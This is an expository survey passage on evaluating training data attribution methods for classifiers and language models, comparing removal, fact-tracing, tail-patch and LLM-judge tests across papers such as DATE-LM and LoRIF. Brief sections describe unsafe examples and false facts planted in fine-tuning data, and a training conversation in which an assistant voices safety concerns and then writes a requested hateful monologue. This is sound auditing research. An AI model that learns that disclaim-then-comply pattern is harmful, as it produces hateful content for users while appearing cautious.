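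Even measures based on retraining can test different things. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes stays the same when the predictions are scaled up, so it can't show whether the predictions are the right size. A method could rank deletions perfectly and still overstate every effect tenfold.

The choice of test also affects how developers tune their methods. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that measures based on retraining need too much computation for tuning, while those that need less, such as finding wrong labels, give only "a partial picture". Tuning the influence function to find wrong labels could favor settings that give more weight to long gradients, which may make its explanations worse.

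To find out whether a method or a test is at fault, researchers should first check whether each test gives consistent results when repeated. If tests A and B have independent errors, and repeated runs of each correlate at $r_A$ and $r_B$, the correlation between the two tests can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. The MAMS correlations between removal amounts (0.09) and between list lengths (0.94) are only rough substitutes for repeated runs, but they give a ceiling of 0.29, so low agreement between the tests on MAMS would be unsurprising even if label agreement and accuracy loss measured the same thing.

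A method known to be correct should also pass the test. For a small logistic regression, researchers can calculate the exact effect of deleting each training instance. If deleting the instance with the largest effect doesn't produce a larger measured change than deleting a random instance of the same class, the test is too noisy. If it does, and an approximate method fails the same test, the problem is in the method. For neural networks, this comparison makes sense only if the method and the test target the same quantity. *Daunce* (2025) uses the query's expected output over the randomness of training as that target.

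Weak controls cause the opposite problem by letting a doubtful method pass. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* includes a removal test with a small network trained on 500 examples. For 100 correctly classified test inputs, deleting the instances chosen by four methods consistently beat random deletion, even when the scores came from an untrained network. Random deletion is therefore too weak a control for claims about a particular trained model.

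Rerunning Zhang and colleagues' removal test properly would take under 280 GPU-hours per dataset. It would require 140 models, covering six methods and a same-class control, two amounts removed, and ten seeds, and each original model took less than two hours on one GPU. If five of the seeds ranked the methods differently from the other five, the test would be unreliable. If the ranking held and removing the examples TracIn++ selected still did no more damage than the same-class control, its high label agreement would not reflect any counterfactual effect beyond the label.

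## Applying the tests to language models

A classifier's prediction, such as "cat", either matches a training label or doesn't, but a language model outputs text, and its training passages have no labels to compare with that text. If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the query is the prompt plus the completion. Requiring passages to have the same wording would exclude relevant ones, and requiring only the same topic would let in almost anything about Marie Curie.

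Repetition in the training data is also a bigger problem for language models. Dozens of articles may state where a person was born, so deleting one changes almost nothing. Few researchers have the compute to retrain a large model for each query. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) needed about 24 GPU-hours in *DATE-LM* to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 conversations. At that rate, checking the explanations of 100 queries separately would take 2,400 GPU-hours per method, with one deletion size and one seed. Repeating the pretraining would take far more.

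### Whether the retrieved text states the same fact

Fact tracing is the closest substitute for the label test. It checks whether the top-ranked passages state the fact in the model's answer. A common benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, comes from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). As *TRAK* (2023) describes it, researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts, then test whether a method ranks the abstracts that express a given fact above the rest. They often measure this by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage.

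The standard baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It doesn't use the model, so it plays the same role for text as raw-pixel similarity does for images.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compares corrected and compressed gradients by cosine similarity. They searched 19.6 million sentences, of which only 2.5 on average stated any given fact. TrackStar beat the other gradient methods, but BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 to 0.001 when the search grew from a few hundred candidates to the full set.

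Chang and colleagues introduced the *tail-patch* test to measure influence without retraining. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and record how much the probability of the answer rises. TrackStar beat BM25 on this test. Many of TrackStar's top passages reinforced the model's predictions about a type of relation or a common name without stating the fact. A passage about another scientist born in Warsaw could have this effect but would fail the fact-tracing test.

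The two measures came closer together as the models grew and trained on more text. However, each query paired the prompt with the correct answer, and the largest model got only 32.4% of the full set of facts right, so some of the explanations were for answers the model wouldn't have given. The same problem arises when a label test uses the true label.

### Paraphrases and repeated facts

The instance test carries over easily, since any training sequence can serve as the query. Exact copies of the query should count as correct answers, because no method can tell them apart by their text. Cosine scores still pass by construction if the query and the stored sequence go through the same calculation. They may fail if researchers split the sequence into a prompt and a completion and compute the query's gradient on the completion alone.

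A paraphrase makes the test harder because a method can no longer pass automatically. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and then asked about each fact in a format that the supporting documents never used. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from those documents.

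When each fact has only one document, the test checks whether a method ranks that document first. TRAK did so about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC, an influence function that uses a structured approximation of the Hessian, did so 70% of the time. The other gradient methods succeeded less than 35% of the time. Cosine similarity of last-layer features also did poorly, although it would automatically pass the ordinary instance test.

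Yu and colleagues then raised the number of differently worded documents per fact to 50 and measured the fraction of them that each method ranked in its top 50. TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries lowered TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

Part of the decline may be correct behavior, since an accurate leave-one-out score would be tiny for each of 50 interchangeable documents. The test counts every supporting document as a right answer, so it is better suited to checking claims about the group than claims about each document.

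But the researchers also found a flaw in the scores. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of the gradient on the right. In a document that taught the model a fact, the token that states the fact is often such a token, and averaging over the whole document lets uninformative tokens outweigh it. This is the language-model version of the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described.

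Dropping the factor $1-p$ and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting with 50 documents per fact. Either change alone raised recall only to 0.30 or 0.35. This repair is ideally suited to invented facts that occupy a few tokens. Yu and colleagues also report that dropping $1-p$ improved results in retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX by up to 4.9 times. That is better evidence that the change does more than help a method pass their own test.

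### DATE-LM and planted behavior

DATE-LM covers three tasks: selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues compare attribution methods with baselines that don't estimate influence, including BM25, trained text classifiers and RepSim, the cosine similarity of last-layer features at the final token.

The baselines often performed better. In one experiment, selecting data with a classifier that rates the educational value of text gave an average benchmark score of 50.63, compared with 50.26 for Grad-Cos and 49.83 for random selection. Grad-Cos needed about 11 times as much compute as random selection.

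For the second task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then made the task harder by adding conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A value of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. LESS is a version of Grad-Cos that adjusts gradients as the optimizer does, and Wildguard is a safety classifier.

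| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim and LESS had partly been finding harmful subjects instead of harmful answers. The refusals therefore do the same job as the subclass test.

Removal gave erratic results. RepSim detected the unsafe examples from one set, JailbreakBench, almost perfectly, scoring 0.980. Yet after the researchers deleted its top 30 examples and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of fully harmful answers rose from 60% to 74%. A model trained without any unsafe examples gave 56%. Deleting mostly unsafe examples is unlikely to make a model less safe, so retraining noise is a more likely explanation for the rise. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 30 prompts, each answered five times.

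### Removing the source of a false answer

In the factual experiment, Jiao and colleagues chose 20 entity swaps and changed the answer to a false one in half of the training examples about each entity. For example, one altered example says that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada instead of Italy. The model then generalized the swap and gave Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. The training set had 5,473 examples, 3,000 of them irrelevant.

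The queries were held-out questions that the model answered with the swapped entity in all five attempts. For each method, the researchers deleted the ten top-ranked examples per entity, retrained the model and measured how often it still gave the swapped answer. In the table, recall is the share of relevant examples that a method ranked in its top 50. The last three columns give the remaining rate of false answers, so lower is better. DataInf is another approximation of the influence function.

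| Method | Recall, Pythia 1B | Recall, Llama 1B | Recall, Llama 8B | False answers, Pythia 1B | False answers, Llama 1B | False answers, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
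| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 0.155 | 0.194 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 0.155 | 0.148 | – |

Grad-Cos beat BM25 and RepSim on every model, which supports Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods outperform the baselines. But the conclusion doesn't hold for every attribution method. On the largest model, Grad-Dot did worst and RepSim beat LESS.

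Here, recall predicts the results of removal fairly well and takes less compute to measure. The rank correlation between recall and the reduction in false answers is 0.72 for Pythia, 0.58 for the small Llama and 1.00 for the large Llama, though each figure is based on only five to seven methods. The two measures probably agree because a method does well on both by finding the same planted examples. Even so, RepSim and Grad-Cos had almost the same recall on the large model, but deleting the examples they chose left 20% of the false answers for RepSim and 1% for Grad-Cos.

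The falls are hard to interpret. Every query starts at 100% because Jiao and colleagues selected questions that the original model consistently got wrong in the planted way. On average, each entity had about 62 altered examples, so at least 50 remained after the deletion, alongside a similar number of correct ones. A second model trained on such contradictory data could easily answer differently even if nothing were deleted. Jiao and colleagues don't report results from retraining with nothing deleted or after a random deletion. They average over five rounds of answering, which doesn't remove the differences between training runs.

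The share of false answers on all the held-out questions is a rough substitute for the missing control. It was 9% for Pythia, 14% for the small Llama and 44% for the large one. If a retrained model's mistakes were unrelated to the original model's, it would answer about that share of the queries falsely. Pythia's results, 12% to 18%, are close to this level, so retraining alone might explain most of the fall. Pythia had at most about 25 queries, too few to separate the methods. On the large Llama, every method ended well below 44%, which is better evidence that the deletions mattered. The gap there between Grad-Cos and the other methods is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with more seeds.

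### Why BM25 wins some comparisons

Jiao and colleagues designed the swaps to break the overlap in wording that helps BM25. On FTRACE, which uses real facts, the ranking for the same large Llama is reversed. BM25 has a recall of 0.866, compared with 0.257 for Grad-Cos and 0.036 for LESS. Yu and colleagues' invented function names also favor BM25. BM25's rank therefore depends heavily on how much wording the queries share with the supporting passages.

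On FTRACE, BM25 retrieved better than LESS, but deleting the passages it chose did less damage. The large Llama still answered 39% of questions correctly after retraining without BM25's passages, compared with 29% after retraining without LESS's. LESS may have found influential passages that don't state the facts. But the model had probably learned many of these facts in pretraining, and without a random-deletion control it isn't clear how much either result depends on which passages were removed. Using invented facts avoids the pretraining problem, but the test would still need the control.

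### When a language model judges the relevance

Most outputs aren't single facts, so there is often no list of correct passages to check against. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge instead. They compared LoRIF, an influence-function method that stores gradients in a heavily compressed form, with an earlier method, LoGRA. For 1,000 queries on each of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the query and the top training example from each method, and rated each example from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

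| | OLMo, LoRIF | OLMo, LoGRA | Apertus, LoRIF | Apertus, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| Completely irrelevant | 17.8% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 39.1% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

LoRIF won 35% of the comparisons on OLMo, lost 8%, and tied the rest. In more than a quarter of cases, both methods returned the same example. The evaluation included no random or BM25 baseline, so it doesn't show how high a relevance score of 3 is for a corpus with millions of examples.

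These ratings measure plausibility. The judge sees two pieces of text and nothing about the model, so it would give the same rating if the model had never trained on the example. A good search engine could get an excellent score without any access to the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't directly measure causal influence, and their own comparison on OLMo shows the difference:

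| Measure | RepSim | LoGRA | LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance of the top example | 2.83 | 2.49 | 3.04 |
| Tail-patch score (%) | 0.144 | 0.546 | 0.986 |

RepSim's examples look more relevant than LoGRA's, but in the tail-patch test, training on RepSim's examples raises the probability of the output much less. The test favors methods that compare gradients, because for a plain gradient step, the rise in the output's log-probability is approximately the learning rate times the Grad-Dot score. It also measures the effect of one more training step on an example, not how the model would differ if it had been trained without that example. A new passage that was never in the training set could therefore get a high score.

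One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why neither measure is conclusive. LoRIF and LoGRA both returned the same training conversation for many different sensitive queries. In it, the assistant voices safety concerns and then writes the hateful monologue the user requested. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. That would be a valuable discovery for a safety audit, and a text search would have missed it. But an outlier with a large gradient would also come up for many unrelated queries, as happened in image classifiers. Deleting this conversation and others like it, then retraining a smaller model, could help distinguish between these two explanations.

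Li and colleagues ran removal tests on a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. In one, they trained on 1,024 text sequences and deleted 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time, using 50 seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had 0.365. This test measures deletion effects much more carefully than most, but it covers random sequences instead of the top-ranked ones a user would see.

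A second experiment deleted the top 128 of 232,585 sequences for each of ten queries. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the query's text, rose by 0.87 with LoRIF's choices and 0.90 with LoGRA's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge's clear preference for LoRIF on the larger models therefore does not show that the method's top examples matter more to the output.

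### Systems that claim only similarity

Some explanations don't need to show that training data influenced an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that links its outputs to input tokens, human-readable concepts and training data. In the paper's workflow, a developer diagnoses an output through its concepts or input features, retrieves "similar training data" and corrects the behavior by strengthening or weakening a concept. This correction doesn't change the training data, so it can work even if the retrieved passages didn't affect the output.

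If a method is meant to show only that the model represents two texts similarly, a failed removal test isn't evidence against it, and neither is a low tail-patch score like RepSim's. Paraphrase retrieval is a fairer test. So is distinguishing refusals from harmful answers, provided that a simple classifier trained on the model's features can do it.

Model randomization is the most important test for such a system, because the claim is about this model's representation. An untrained network is easy to beat, so a different trained model or a general-purpose text encoder is a better comparison. If they all return the same passages as the original model, the explanation reveals little that is specific to that model, though it may still be useful for reading around a topic.

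A relevance judge is an imperfect test of whether a similarity score is faithful to the model. The model may represent two passages alike for a reason that a reader can't see, and a faithful score should then return a passage that the judge rates as irrelevant. The judge can still show whether users will find the results sensible, which matters if the system is meant for them.

Explanations shown to users have to stay within the same limits. Evidence from removal is necessary for saying "The model said this because of these passages" or for planning to fix the model by deleting them, but not for saying "The model represents these passages similarly." Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which can show that a model's features contain some information without showing that the model uses it.
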